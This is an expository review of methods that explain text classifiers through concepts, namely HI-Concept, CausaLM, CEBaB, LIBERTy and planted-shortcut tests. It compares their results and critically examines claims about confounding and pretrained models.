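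An otherwise sensible concept can also contain a shortcut. The keywords of the most influential world-politics concept include "gt", which is probably left over from the code for the ">" sign on web pages. If BERT uses "gt", that would be a shortcut. HI-Concept maximises a concept's effect regardless of whether the concept is legitimate, so a person has to judge that, and could check whether BERT uses "gt" by deleting it from the articles.

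### CausaLM and named concepts

If a developer already suspects that a classifier relies on a particular concept, *CausaLM* (Feder, Oved and colleagues, 2021) offers a way to estimate how much that concept affects the classifier. In the paper's running example, a classifier judges the sentiment of political commentary. Its predictions correlate with the politician's name, but writers also use different adjectives for different politicians, so the classifier may be responding only to the adjectives. Ideally, one would measure the adjectives' effect by comparing each article with an otherwise identical version without adjectives. Such versions are hard to produce for most concepts, so CausaLM changes BERT's hidden representation instead.

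The method involves two kinds of concept. The treated concept is the one whose effect the researcher wants to know. The control concepts are correlated with it and must survive the intervention. Before BERT learns the classification task, CausaLM trains it further on a combined loss:

L = L_words + L_sentences + L_control − λ L_treated

The first two terms are the losses for BERT's usual pretraining tasks, predicting hidden words and predicting whether one sentence follows another, and they preserve its general knowledge of language. The third term measures how badly a small classifier predicts the control concept from the representation, so minimising it keeps that information available. The last term is the same measure for the treated concept, with a minus sign. Training still improves the treated concept's classifier, but it changes BERT's representation to make that classifier fail.

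For adjectives, the researchers hide all the adjectives in a text and an equal number of other words, and the small classifier has to tell which of the hidden words were adjectives. The control task is to identify the part of speech of every other word. They then train one sentiment classifier on the original BERT and another on the altered version. The estimated effect is the average difference between their predictions:

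TReATE = average over texts of Σ | P_original(label) − P_altered(label) |

where the sum runs over the labels.

Researchers can check the altered representation in two ways without knowing the true effect. A new classifier should no longer detect the treated concept in it, but should still detect the control concept. In the experiments, accuracy on the treated concept fell almost to chance for gender and adjectives, and less far for race and topics. Accuracy on the control concepts fell by only 2 to 10 points. Feder and colleagues point out that information about a concept may remain in the representation even when this classifier can't use it.

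Control concepts can make a large difference to the estimate. Feder and colleagues wrote simple sentences about people's moods and paired each with a version that changes the person's gender, so they could measure the true effect of gender on a classifier. When gender and mood were uncorrelated in the data, the true effect was 0.086 and CausaLM estimated 0.125. INLP, which deletes a concept from the representation without protecting any others, estimated 0.313. Feder and colleagues suggest that it deleted other useful information along with gender.

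The two-feature example shows how this happens. Suppose a researcher wants the effect of e, the trailer feature that the classifier ignores. Since z predicts e correctly in 90% of reviews, a representation that contains z still reveals a lot about e. Training BERT to hide e completely would therefore destroy z, the predictions would change, and the researcher would attribute the change to trailers. Making z a control concept counters this, but no representation can preserve z fully and leave e undetectable. This conflict worsens as the correlation between z and e grows, which is when the researcher most needs to separate them.

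Training a second classifier can also hide a real effect. If the altered representation has lost z but kept e, the new classifier will learn to use e, and its predictions will differ from the original ones in only 100 of the 1,000 reviews, whereas setting z to 0 in the original classifier changes 500 predictions. TReATE can be much smaller than the original classifier's reliance on a concept because it measures the change in predictions after a new classifier has adapted to losing that concept.

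CausaLM also depends on assumptions about how the texts arose. The researcher has to draw a causal graph, a diagram of the concepts that shape the text and how they influence one another, and choose the control concepts from it. The method doesn't control for confounders missing from the graph. It can also only remove a concept, not replace it with an alternative. This suits adjectives, which a text can do without, but an English sentence about a person usually has to indicate a gender, so the natural comparison is between "he" and "she".

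### When each method is suitable

HI-Concept and sparse autoencoders are suitable when a developer knows that a classifier makes strange mistakes but not why. They need no concept labels or causal graph, and one training run produces a list of candidates. HI-Concept took less than four minutes for BERT on IMDb. However, the developer has to work out what each direction represents, and the list may omit rare or unexpected features. For naming a shortcut, ClassifSAE is probably a better start than HI-Concept because its concepts are more coherent, although HI-Concept's have larger effects.

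CausaLM is better suited to a specific question about a concept that is spread throughout the text, such as whether a film's genre affects the predicted rating. It requires a way to detect that concept and its likely confounders in the training texts, and a separate training run for each concept. A developer who has found a vague direction with HI-Concept could name it, label some texts for it, and then use CausaLM to test its effect while controlling for related concepts.

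Both methods are unnecessarily indirect for a word such as "trailer" or an actor's name. Editing the word out of the text, as in the previous section, measures its effect without a concept model or a second classifier.

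## Checking concept explanations against known effects

In the two-feature example above, a concept model built only on mentions of trailers matched 90% of the classifier's predictions, although the classifier ignored trailers. Agreement with the predictions therefore doesn't show that an explanation is right. A stricter test compares an explanation method's estimate of a concept's effect on the model with the real effect. Researchers can measure the real effect by running the model on two texts that differ only in that concept. People have produced such pairs by editing texts, and language models have produced them by writing texts to a specification. Researchers can also plant a cue in the training data, so they know from the start what the model relies on.

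### Restaurant reviews edited one aspect at a time

*CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlink and colleagues, 2022) was the first large test of this kind on text. Crowd workers were asked to rewrite 2,299 reviews from OpenTable, a restaurant booking site, so that one aspect (food, service, ambiance or noise) became positive, became negative or disappeared, and to leave everything else unchanged. This brought the collection to 15,089 texts. Five workers then labelled the aspects of each text, and five gave it an overall rating from one to five stars. In 99% of the edits, the majority label for the edited aspect matched the intended change.

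The researchers fine-tuned BERT and three other networks to predict the star rating. The training set contained only one version of each review, so the networks couldn't learn the effect of an aspect by comparing versions. For each test pair, the real effect of the edit on a network is

effect = N(edited text) − N(original text)

where N is the list of probabilities that the network gives to the five ratings. Abraham and colleagues call this the individual causal concept effect. Its average over many pairs is the causal concept effect (CaCE) that Goyal and colleagues defined.

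Workers also rated the edited texts, so the effect on BERT can be compared with the effect on readers. The table shows the average change in stars when an aspect changes from negative to positive.

| Aspect | Readers | BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.84 | 1.90 |
| Service | 0.98 | 1.42 |
| Ambiance | 0.93 | 1.27 |
| Noise | 0.72 | 0.75 |

Abraham and colleagues consider the two columns well aligned, but BERT reacted to service about 45% more strongly than readers did, possibly because good service and good food go together in the training reviews and BERT uses service as a sign of both. They did not test this explanation. This comparison may be more useful for finding shortcuts than the scores of the explanation methods, because it shows where a model gives a concept too much weight.

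### One review pair worked through

The paper illustrates the edits with a short invented review, "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter", which has four stars. Making the food negative gives "Terrible lobster, excellent decor, but rude waiter", with two stars. Suppose a classifier gives these two texts the following probabilities:

| | 1 star | 2 stars | 3 stars | 4 stars | 5 stars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
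| Original | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| Edited | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Real effect | +0.15 | +0.35 | 0 | −0.35 | −0.15 |

An explanation method has to estimate the bottom row without access to the edited text. Its error is the average distance between the real and the estimated effects:

error = (1/n) Σ Dist(real effect, estimated effect)

where the sum runs over the n pairs. Abraham and colleagues use three distances. The L2 distance is the ordinary straight-line distance between the two rows of numbers. The cosine distance compares only their direction, and is 0 for the same direction, 1 for unrelated directions and 2 for opposite ones. The norm difference compares only their overall size. Three possible estimates for the lobster review would score as follows:

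| Estimated effect | L2 | Cosine | Norm difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right direction but too small (+0.10, +0.20, 0, −0.20, −0.10) | 0.22 | 0.00 | 0.22 |
| Right size but opposite direction (−0.15, −0.35, 0, +0.35, +0.15) | 1.08 | 2.00 | 0.00 |
| No effect (all zeros) | 0.54 | undefined | 0.54 |

Judged by the norm difference alone, the second estimate would be perfect, even though it implies that terrible lobster improves a review. The L2 distance is the most complete of the three metrics, but it favors small estimates. A method that always estimates zero has an L2 error equal to the average size of the real effects, which is lower than the error of a method that estimates large effects in the wrong direction.

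### How simple baselines and causal methods compared

Approx, the simplest method in the comparison, looks for another real review with the aspect labels that the edited text should have, then subtracts the classifier's output for the original from the classifier's output for that review. CONEXP takes the average output for all reviews with negative food and subtracts the average for all reviews with positive food, ignoring any other differences between the two groups. S-Learner fits a logistic regression that predicts the classifier's output from the four aspect labels, then changes one label and keeps the other three fixed.

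The other four methods, introduced in the previous section, work on the hidden representation. TCAV and ConceptSHAP score concept directions, while INLP and CausaLM remove a concept. Only CausaLM protects a correlated concept. The table shows their errors for BERT with five ratings, where lower is better. "Random" is the difference between two random lists of probabilities.

| Method | Controls for other aspects | L2 | Cosine | Norm difference |
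|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | No | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Approx | No | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.44 |
| CONEXP | No | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| S-Learner | Yes | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| TCAV | No | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| ConceptSHAP | No | 1.25 | 1.11 | 0.56 |
| INLP | No | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| CausaLM | Yes | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.68 |

Approx estimated effect sizes best and was close to the best on direction. With two labels, positive and negative, its L2 error for BERT was 0.19, compared with 0.31 for S-Learner and 0.57 for CausaLM. INLP estimated direction about as well as Approx for BERT, but its cosine distance for GPT-2 was 1.00, no better than random.

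TCAV's estimates had no relation to the direction of the real effects. Its L2 error is almost the same as its norm difference, which happens when estimates are close to zero, so a method that always estimated zero would probably have an L2 error of about 0.8 here. Only S-Learner had a clearly lower error.

Of the two methods that control for confounding, S-Learner did better than CONEXP on all three distances and CausaLM did worse on all three. Neither comparison isolates the benefit of causal control. S-Learner had the added advantage of using predicted labels for all four aspects of the review being explained, which CONEXP did not use. CausaLM was at a disadvantage because it can only remove a concept, so it gives the same estimate whether the food becomes bad or goes unmentioned. It also controlled for only the single most correlated aspect. Finally, it trains a second classifier, and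 Abraham and colleagues suggest that methods do better when they stay close to the original model.

CEBaB therefore offers some support for the simple precaution of holding other concepts fixed, but not for causal methods in general. It also can't show how a method handles a word that a good classifier should ignore, because all four aspects it tests are legitimate reasons for a rating.

### Texts generated from a causal model

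Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, replace the human editors with a set of equations and a language model. One of their datasets consists of simulated interviews in which personnel staff ask working nurses about themselves and their jobs, and the classifier has to predict whether a nurse will experience violence at work. An equation sets each fact about the nurse. The one for the department is

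D = round(0.5 G + 0.4 R + 0.4 + ε), kept between 0 and 3

where G is 1 for a man and 0 for a woman, R is a code for race, and ε is random noise that stands for everything else. The values of D mean family practice (0), intensive care (1), psychiatry (2) and emergency (3).

In a published example, the nurse is a man with R = 0 who works in psychiatry. If ε is 0.7, the sum is 1.6, which rounds to 2. To make the nurse a woman, the program sets G to 0 and keeps ε at 0.7. The sum falls to 1.1, which rounds to 1, so the nurse now works in intensive care. GPT-4o writes both interviews from the resulting facts, using the same template and background details. It always picks the most likely next word, so chance doesn't add further differences.

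The second dataset contains patients' descriptions of symptoms, labelled as migraine, sinusitis or influenza. The third contains personal statements from job applicants, which the classifier rates by quality. Each dataset has between 932 and 1,317 pairs, and the texts average over 300 words. Toker and colleagues explained five models. They fine-tuned DeBERTa, T5 and a small Qwen model, and only prompted Llama-3.1 and GPT-4o.

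The test covered eight explanation methods. Five use matching, which finds existing texts that have the new value of the concept and otherwise resemble the original. FT Match measures resemblance with a DeBERTa network fine-tuned for the same task, PT Match uses DeBERTa without fine-tuning, and ST Match uses a general network for comparing sentences. Approx and ConVecs compare predicted concept values. The sixth method uses the language model Gemini to edit the original text. The seventh, LEACE, deletes a concept from the hidden representation. The eighth, ConceptSHAP, gives only an overall ranking of concepts, not scores for individual texts.

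The error in the next table is the average of the three distances from CEBaB. Order-faithfulness measures whether an explanation ranks effects correctly. For example, if changing a nurse's gender raises the predicted probability of violence more than changing the nurse's age does, the estimated effects should be in the same order. The score is the share of such comparisons that the explanation orders correctly.

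| Method | Error (lower is better) | Order-faithfulness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| FT Match | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| ConVecs | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Approx | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| ST Match | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| PT Match | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| Edits by Gemini | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| LEACE (symptom data and fine-tuned models only) | 0.65 | 0.46 |

These results confirm that simple matching is hard to beat, but FT Match's lead is partly due to its similarity to the model being explained. It uses the same kind of network as DeBERTa for matching, and its error was 0.16 when it explained DeBERTa. When it explained GPT-4o, its error was 0.48, not much better than ConVecs (0.52) and Approx (0.53).

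ConceptSHAP again did poorly. It ordered 44% of concept pairs correctly on the nurse data, 33% on the symptoms and 45% on the job applications, whereas a random ranking would get about half right. Toker and colleagues gave it directions for named concepts instead of letting it discover its own, so the result doesn't cover ConceptSHAP as Yeh and colleagues designed it. Neither CEBaB nor LIBERTy tested HI-Concept. Testing it would first require matching the concepts it discovers to the named ones.

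Edits by a language model produced better estimates than matching on CEBaB, but worse estimates than every form of matching on LIBERTy. Telling Gemini more about the causal structure didn't help much. In a smaller test on the job applications, the error was 0.57 with a causal prompt that identified which concepts to hold fixed and which might change, and 0.54 with a prompt that only listed all the concepts. The LIBERTy paper nevertheless describes the causal prompt as the best.

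### What counts as the effect of a concept

The nurse example also shows that LIBERTy measures a different effect from CEBaB. Changing the gender also changed the department, so the measured effect of gender includes the effect of the new department. A classifier that used only the department would still appear sensitive to gender.

GPT-4o may be such a case. Changing a nurse's race shifted its predicted probabilities by a total of 0.72, more than for any of the other four models. Changing the department shifted them by 1.20, and the department depends partly on race, so these figures don't show how much GPT-4o relied on race itself. In the job applications, gender affects an applicant's quality only through other facts such as education and work experience, so a classifier that used gender directly would be using a shortcut. Gender can have the same total effect on that classifier as on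 one that uses only the applicant's education. A developer who suspects a shortcut usually needs the direct effect, measured with the rest of the text unchanged, which CEBaB's edits are at least meant to provide.

Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations*, spell out the assumptions behind such choices. They write an input as

x = α(z, w)

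where z is the list of named concepts, w is everything else in the input, and α is a mapping that must also work in reverse. The explainer needs a causal model of how the concepts affect one another, which determines whether a change of gender should also change the department. The list of concepts has to cover enough of what the model uses. Finally, w must be independent of z.

The last assumption is a problem for spurious words. If "trailer" is not on the list of concepts, it belongs to w. If it is also more common in reviews that praise the acting, then w and z are not independent, and an explanation may attribute part of the effect of "trailer" to acting. Bjøru and colleagues tried their framework on photographs of faces and used the whole photograph as w, which can't be independent of features visible in it, such as glasses. Finding a suitable w for text is probably no easier.

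### Human edits and generated texts

Human editors work with real reviews, but they don't always change only one thing. In one CEBaB pair, an editor changed "We hated our afternoon at Shorebreak!" to "We loved our afternoon at Shorebreak!" According to the majority labels, the ambiance goes from negative to unmentioned, yet the rating rises from one star to five. A method that correctly estimated a small effect for ambiance would have a large error on this pair. Edits with the same goal can also lead to different ratings. CEBaB contains 176 cases in which the same review has two such edits. In most of them, the two ratings differ by no more than one star, but a one-star difference is still larger than the average effect of removing a mention of noise, which is about half a star.

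Toker and colleagues have a more basic objection. People and language models both tend to make the smallest edit that changes the concept. They argue that a test based on human edits therefore measures how well a method imitates human editing, and that this is why language models did so well on CEBaB.

LIBERTy has a similar bias in favour of matching, because the texts available for matching come from the same equations and GPT-4o prompts as the correct answers. Gemini has no access to the value of ε, 0.7, which implies that a female nurse would work in intensive care. Some of its error therefore comes from missing information rather than poor editing. Human checkers found 94% of the intended facts stated or implied in the generated texts overall, but only 85% in the job applications.

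Human edits seem the better model for testing explanations of a spurious word, because they aim to change one feature and nothing else. Generated texts are cheaper, and the equations behind them would make it easy to control how strongly two concepts are correlated. Toker and colleagues kept the relationships between concepts fixed in each dataset, as did Abraham and colleagues, so neither test shows whether the explanations' errors grow with confounding.

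### Planting a word and looking for it

Tests with planted cues most closely resemble the problem of spurious words. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) tested methods that give each word in a text an importance score. They added artificial tokens to film-review sentences from SST-2, full IMDb reviews and Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity. In the simplest version, one token always went with one label. In another, a token determined the label only if a second token was also present. In the third, two tokens appeared together and their order determined the label. The last two versions imitate real shortcuts such as "3 out of 10" in a review, where no single word reveals the rating.

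Texts with planted tokens made up a sixth of each training set. To check that the models used them, the researchers built test sets in which only the tokens predicted the label. BERT models trained with the tokens scored 99.9% on average, and those trained without them scored 50%. The planted tokens lowered BERT's accuracy on the ordinary test sets by at most 0.6 points, so a developer would not have noticed the shortcut from accuracy alone.

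A good method should put the planted tokens at the top of its ranking. Precision is the share of the top k words that are planted tokens, where k is the number of tokens in the shortcut. Mean rank is the position of the last planted token in the ranking, averaged over texts. If a method ranks two planted tokens first and ninth, its precision for that text is 50% and its rank is 9.

Bastings and colleagues compared four families of methods. The gradient method measures how much the output responds to a small change in a word's vector. Gradient times input multiplies that response by the vector. Integrated gradients averages the response over a series of steps from a blank text to the real one. LIME hides random words and fits a simple model to the resulting predictions. Some of the most popular versions did poorly even on simple shortcuts, while one that other researchers had considered too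 simplistic did very well on BERT. The results also depended on small details, such as whether a method used the final probabilities or the scores the model computes them from.

The methods can also give contradictory rankings for real words. In one sentence about a film, a version of the gradient method ranked "eastwood" the most important word, while gradient times input and LIME ranked it last. A developer who suspected that the model relied on names could not have told from the highlights whether it did.

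A planted token is easier to find than a word like "trailer" because it always predicts the label correctly in the planted examples and has no meaning of its own. A weak shortcut that affects only some predictions might rank much lower. Finding a planted token also doesn't show that a method would avoid flagging a word the model doesn't use.

### Cues that the user doesn't know about

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested both problems, but on images. They added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to X-rays and pictures of dogs, always in images of the same class. They counted a model as relying on a cue if adding it changed more than 85% of the model's predictions of other classes to that class. For the comparison models, the figure had to be below 10%.

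Methods that highlight important parts of an image highlighted the tag even when the model ignored it. On the dog pictures, the gradient method's highlights had a similarity of 0.71 to a perfect map of the tag when the model used the tag, and 0.76 when it didn't. The other three methods' scores also differed little between the two models. A highlighted word in a text may likewise be conspicuous without affecting the prediction, so the developer still has to remove it and check whether the prediction changes.

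TCAV gave fewer false alarms. It detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested them as concepts, but it missed the blur. When the researchers tested only medically relevant concepts, TCAV's scores did not detectably differ between models that used a planted cue and models that didn't.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use. About half had trained a machine learning model, and some knew that the classifier might rely on a spurious cue. The table shows the median answers on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely).

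| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Model with shortcut, no warning | Sound model, warning | Model with shortcut, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad (highlights) | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV (concepts) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both a warning and TCAV's scores rejected the faulty model. Without a warning, highlights and concept scores made people more cautious, but only lowered the median rating from 4 to 3, the middle of the scale. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion. It proposes a way to compare all types of explanation on unknown cues and argues that some may be effective.

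These experiments used images, and words are easier to list and count than blurred backgrounds. A developer working with text can therefore search the training data for words that predict the label and learn which ones to suspect, whereas the unwarned participants did not know what to look for. Word counts do not reveal shortcuts in style or tone, so for those the developer may be in much the same position as the participants.

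## Whether causal concept discovery helps more as confounding grows

Zhao and colleagues argue that HI-Concept's advantage over ConceptSHAP grows with confounding, and that it therefore helps most with large pretrained language models, which they expect to contain more spurious correlations. The tests in the previous section can't settle this because the correlations between concepts didn't vary.

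### How to test the claim

Suppose a sentiment classifier uses what a review says about the acting and ignores mentions of trailers, and let r be the correlation between the two topics. An experimenter could build several sets of reviews that differ only in r, train a classifier on each set, and explain every classifier with both a causal and a non-causal method. If the causal method's lead changes steadily with r, then

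lead = a + b·r

Here a is the lead when the two topics are unrelated, and b is how much the lead grows as r rises from 0 to 1. The claim is that b is positive. A positive a is not evidence for this claim, because a method that is better than its rival regardless of confounding would also have one.

Other things can change the lead too, so the experimenter has to keep the label frequencies, the difficulty of the task and the settings of both methods the same at every level of r. Training also varies by chance, so each level needs several runs with different random seeds to distinguish a trend from noise.

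The classifier should ignore trailers at every level of r. This is difficult to ensure, because a higher r also makes trailers a better predictor of the label, and the classifier may start to use them. An explanation that names trailers would then be correct. The experimenter can check whether the classifier uses trailers by adding them to some reviews, removing them from others and rerunning the classifier.

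Both methods also have to reproduce most of the classifier's predictions, because if one fails to, the other's better score is no evidence about confounding. Finally, the score should not be one that only one of the methods optimises. A suitable score would be the difference between the estimated and real effects of changing the input.

### HI-Concept's experiment with shapes

Zhao and colleagues' only experiment with a controlled level of confounding uses images instead of text. It extends a test that Yeh and colleagues designed for ConceptSHAP. For each image, a program selects which of 15 shapes to include and scatters them over a blank canvas in random colours. Each image has 15 true-or-false labels, which depend only on the first five shapes. For example, the first label is true if shape 4 is present or if shapes 1 and 3 are not both present. A small convolutional network, a type commonly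 used for images, trains on 48,000 images to predict the labels and is tested on another 12,000.

In the original design the shapes are independent, but Zhao and colleagues link shape 1 to shape 6, shape 2 to shape 7, and so on. Shape 6 appears with probability p if shape 1 is present and with probability 1 − p if it is absent. They link shapes 6 to 10 with shapes 11 to 15 in the same way.

The correlation follows from p. Shape 1 is present in half of the images, and so is shape 6, because 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5. Both are present with probability 0.5p, so their covariance is 0.5p − 0.25. Each has a variance of 0.25, which gives

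r = (0.5p − 0.25) / 0.25 = 2p − 1

Zhao and colleagues tested p at 0.50, 0.65 and 0.75, which therefore correspond to correlations of 0, 0.3 and 0.5. Shape 11 depends on shape 1 only through shape 6, so their correlation is r², which is at most 0.25.

| p | r | Network's accuracy | ConceptSHAP ΔAcc | HI-Concept ΔAcc | Lead in ΔAcc | Lead in CaCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 95.4% | 6.1 | 9.4 | 3.3 | 0.032 |
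| 0.65 | 0.3 | 99.0% | 3.5 | 6.8 | 3.3 | 0.046 |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 96.1% | 6.0 | 12.2 | 6.2 | 0.054 |

ΔAcc is in percentage points. Both methods recovered more than 97% of the network's predictions at every level, so the baseline works here.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that HI-Concept's lead grows with confounding. Its lead in CaCE increases as r rises to 0.3 and again at 0.5. Its lead in ΔAcc is 3.3 points when the shapes are unrelated, stays the same at r = 0.3, and nearly doubles at r = 0.5. However, the lead with unrelated shapes can't come from resisting confounding. It probably reflects the causality loss, which rewards large effects whatever their source.

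With three levels of confounding and one random seed, such a pattern is weak evidence. If confounding made no difference and the leads varied at random, the largest lead would fall at the highest level one time in three, and all three leads would increase with confounding one time in six.

The network also changed between levels. Both methods had their lowest ΔAcc and CaCE at r = 0.3, where the network was most accurate, so the scores may depend as much on the network as on the correlation. ConceptSHAP's ΔAcc was almost the same at r = 0.5 as at r = 0. If confounding had led ConceptSHAP to choose shapes with little effect, its score should have dropped. The gap is wider at r = 0.5 because HI-Concept's score rose, and HI-Concept is trained to maximise something close to that score.

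Zhao and colleagues knew which shapes determine the labels, so they could have used a better score. They could have counted how many of the concepts each method found were among shapes 1 to 5, and checked whether that number fell as r rose. Yeh and colleagues did something similar in the original experiment, where 20 people looked at the images closest to each concept and named the shape those images shared. Zhao and colleagues show three example concepts from HI-Concept but report no such count. They could also have deleted shape 6 from the images and rerun the network to find out whether the network had started to use the linked shapes.

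### Whether pretrained models benefit most

For their second claim, Zhao and colleagues compare models that differ in size and pretraining. They reason that large pretrained models "could encode more correlational information and contain more spurious correlations". They test a six-layer transformer trained from scratch, along with BERT, T5 and a 7-billion-parameter Llama model.

The four baselines were ConceptSHAP, K-means, principal component analysis (PCA) and β-TCVAE. K-means groups similar vectors, PCA finds the directions in which the vectors vary most, and β-TCVAE is a network that compresses the vectors into separate factors. The table gives ΔAcc in points, and its last column compares HI-Concept with whichever baseline had the highest ΔAcc.

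| Dataset and model | Predictions ConceptSHAP recovers | ConceptSHAP | HI-Concept | Lead over ConceptSHAP | Lead over best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb, from scratch | 84.4% | 1.3 | 11.1 | 9.8 | 8.5 |
| IMDb, BERT | 95.8% | 0.1 | 9.0 | 8.9 | 4.9 |
| IMDb, Llama | 18.8% | 1.6 | 28.7 | 27.1 | 27.1 |
| IMDb, T5 | 0.0% | 20.2 | 62.5 | 42.3 | 42.3 |
| AG-News, from scratch | 73.0% | 0.0 | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0.5 |
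| AG-News, BERT | 93.5% | 4.4 | 10.5 | 6.1 | 3.4 |
| AG-News, Llama | 17.0% | 2.8 | 27.8 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| AG-News, T5 | 0.0% | 0.0 | 72.4 | 72.4 | 70.9 |

The fairest comparison is between BERT and the transformer trained from scratch, because both choose from a fixed list of labels and ConceptSHAP works reasonably well on both. HI-Concept's lead over ConceptSHAP is slightly smaller for BERT than for the transformer on both datasets. Its lead over the best baseline is smaller for BERT on IMDb but larger on AG-News. Neither comparison supports a general benefit from pretraining.

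The settings also favoured BERT on IMDb, the only experiment in which the causality loss had a weight of 3 instead of 1. Zhao and colleagues note that a higher weight usually increases ΔAcc, and they recommend choosing the weight "depending on the level of confounding within the dataset". Anyone who raises the weight as confounding grows could see a larger lead because of the weight, even if confounding itself had no effect.

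The leads for Llama and T5 are much larger, but ConceptSHAP failed on both, recovering less than a fifth of Llama's predictions and none of T5's. One possible cause is that concept scores counted as zero below 0.3 for ConceptSHAP but only below 0.1 for HI-Concept. Zhao and colleagues took the 0.3 threshold from the original ConceptSHAP paper, whose text experiment used a small network quite unlike Llama.

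When a concept model recovers so little, its ΔAcc is hard to interpret. For T5 on IMDb, ConceptSHAP has a recovering accuracy of zero and a ΔAcc of 20.2 points. Accuracy can't fall below zero, so removing concepts must have raised it. In the 2023 preprint, Zhao and colleagues give the same ΔAcc but a recovering accuracy of 60.2%, so one of the two recovering accuracies may be a mistake. HI-Concept's ΔAcc for T5 also rises between the versions, from 38.3 to 62.5 points on IMDb and from 52.2 to 72.4 on AG-News, although the listed training settings are the same. Both increases are more than twice HI-Concept's lead on BERT.

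PCA is a more useful comparison for Llama and T5 because it recovered between 85% and 99% of their predictions. HI-Concept's lead over PCA in ΔAcc grows from 11.1 and 7.1 points for the transformer trained from scratch to 28.7 and 27.8 for Llama and over 60 for T5. This is the best evidence for the claim in these experiments. But PCA's ΔAcc was close to zero for every model, so the growth again comes entirely from HI-Concept's own score.

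HI-Concept's score could be higher for Llama and T5 because they can output any word, so a damaged vector can reduce their recovering accuracy to zero. BERT has to choose one of the four topics in AG-News, and will sometimes choose the original one by chance. ΔAcc can therefore be larger in a model that generates text, whether or not its features are confounded.

CaCE, which measures changes in probability, gives a different ranking:

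| Lead over ConceptSHAP in CaCE | From scratch | BERT | Llama | T5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | 0.119 | 0.049 | 0.037 | 0.153 |
| AG-News | 0.046 | 0.033 | 0.037 | 0.075 |

By this measure, Llama benefits less on both datasets than the transformer trained from scratch, and only T5 benefits more. Unlike the other models, Llama learned the task from examples in the prompt, without fine-tuning.

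Zhao and colleagues do not measure confounding in these models. They assume that it increases with size and pretraining, and treat a larger lead as confirmation. A direct test could use one architecture, such as BERT, with and without pretraining, as Tu and colleagues did in their study of shortcuts. Fine-tuning both versions on reviews with several planted correlations would show whether the lead grows faster in the pretrained version.

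### A comparison with a working baseline

Le Bail and colleagues compared seven pretrained models and found that ConceptSHAP recovered between 89% and 98% of the predictions. It recovered 89% for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, so its failure on the older Llama model was not inevitable. The table shows the share of each model's predictions that change when a concept is removed, averaged over four datasets.

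| Model (parameters) | ConceptSHAP | HI-Concept | Lead | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (110 million) | 6.6% | 29.7% | 23.0 | 2.0% |
| DeBERTa (304 million) | 0.5% | 33.8% | 33.3 | 3.4% |
| Pythia (410 million) | 4.0% | 16.8% | 12.8 | 2.0% |
| Pythia (1 billion) | 3.9% | 16.8% | 12.8 | 4.3% |
| GPT-J (6 billion) | 2.9% | 26.2% | 23.3 | 9.0% |
| Mistral (7 billion) | 3.5% | 16.4% | 12.9 | 11.6% |
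| Llama (8 billion) | 2.4% | 7.3% | 4.9 | 16.0% |

HI-Concept's lead over ConceptSHAP does not grow with model size. It is the same for the two models from the Pythia family and smallest for the largest model. The ordinary sparse autoencoder, whose training objective does not reward large effects, does better on the larger models and outperforms HI-Concept on Llama.

These results count against the idea that larger models benefit more from HI-Concept, but they don't show whether pretraining matters, because all seven models are pretrained. Le Bail and colleagues fine-tuned the five smaller models, but they left the two largest unchanged and trained only a set of vectors to place before the text. Among the five fine-tuned models, HI-Concept's lead still has no clear relation to size.

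### CausaLM at several levels of correlation

In CausaLM, Feder and colleagues tested explanations of a text classifier at three levels of correlation between a concept and the label, and compared the estimated effects with measured ones. This correlation is confounding in the data, and it can also cause confounding in the explanation. If women in the training sentences are more often joyful, for instance, features that encode gender and joy will occur together in BERT's hidden representation.

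For adjectives, they started with product and film reviews. To create a moderate correlation, they deleted roughly half of the negative reviews, choosing those with the highest share of adjectives. To strengthen it, they also deleted the positive reviews with the lowest share. The first deletion also leaves about twice as many positive reviews as negative ones. The second restores the balance but leaves about half of the original data.

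For gender and race, they used their 33,738 mood sentences, made from 42 templates, and chose the names so that gender or race correlated with mood. They measured the true effects by deleting the adjectives or by changing the person's gender or race in the test sentences.

The baselines are CONEXP, which compares average predictions, and INLP, which protects no control concept. Effects in the table are total changes in the label probabilities.

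| Concept | Correlation with label | True effect | CausaLM | CONEXP | INLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjectives | 0.056 | 0.397 | 0.385 | 0.010 | – |
| Adjectives | 0.400 | 0.376 | 0.351 | 0.094 | – |
| Adjectives | 0.760 | 0.634 | 0.603 | 0.126 | – |
| Gender | 0.001 | 0.086 | 0.125 | 0.020 | 0.313 |
| Gender | 0.074 | 0.113 | 0.135 | 0.076 | 0.331 |
| Gender | 0.245 | 0.210 | 0.241 | 0.057 | 0.437 |
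| Race | 0.005 | 0.014 | 0.046 | 0.080 | 0.591 |
| Race | 0.069 | 0.027 | 0.040 | 0.044 | 0.621 |
| Race | 0.242 | 0.345 | 0.332 | 0.190 | 0.650 |

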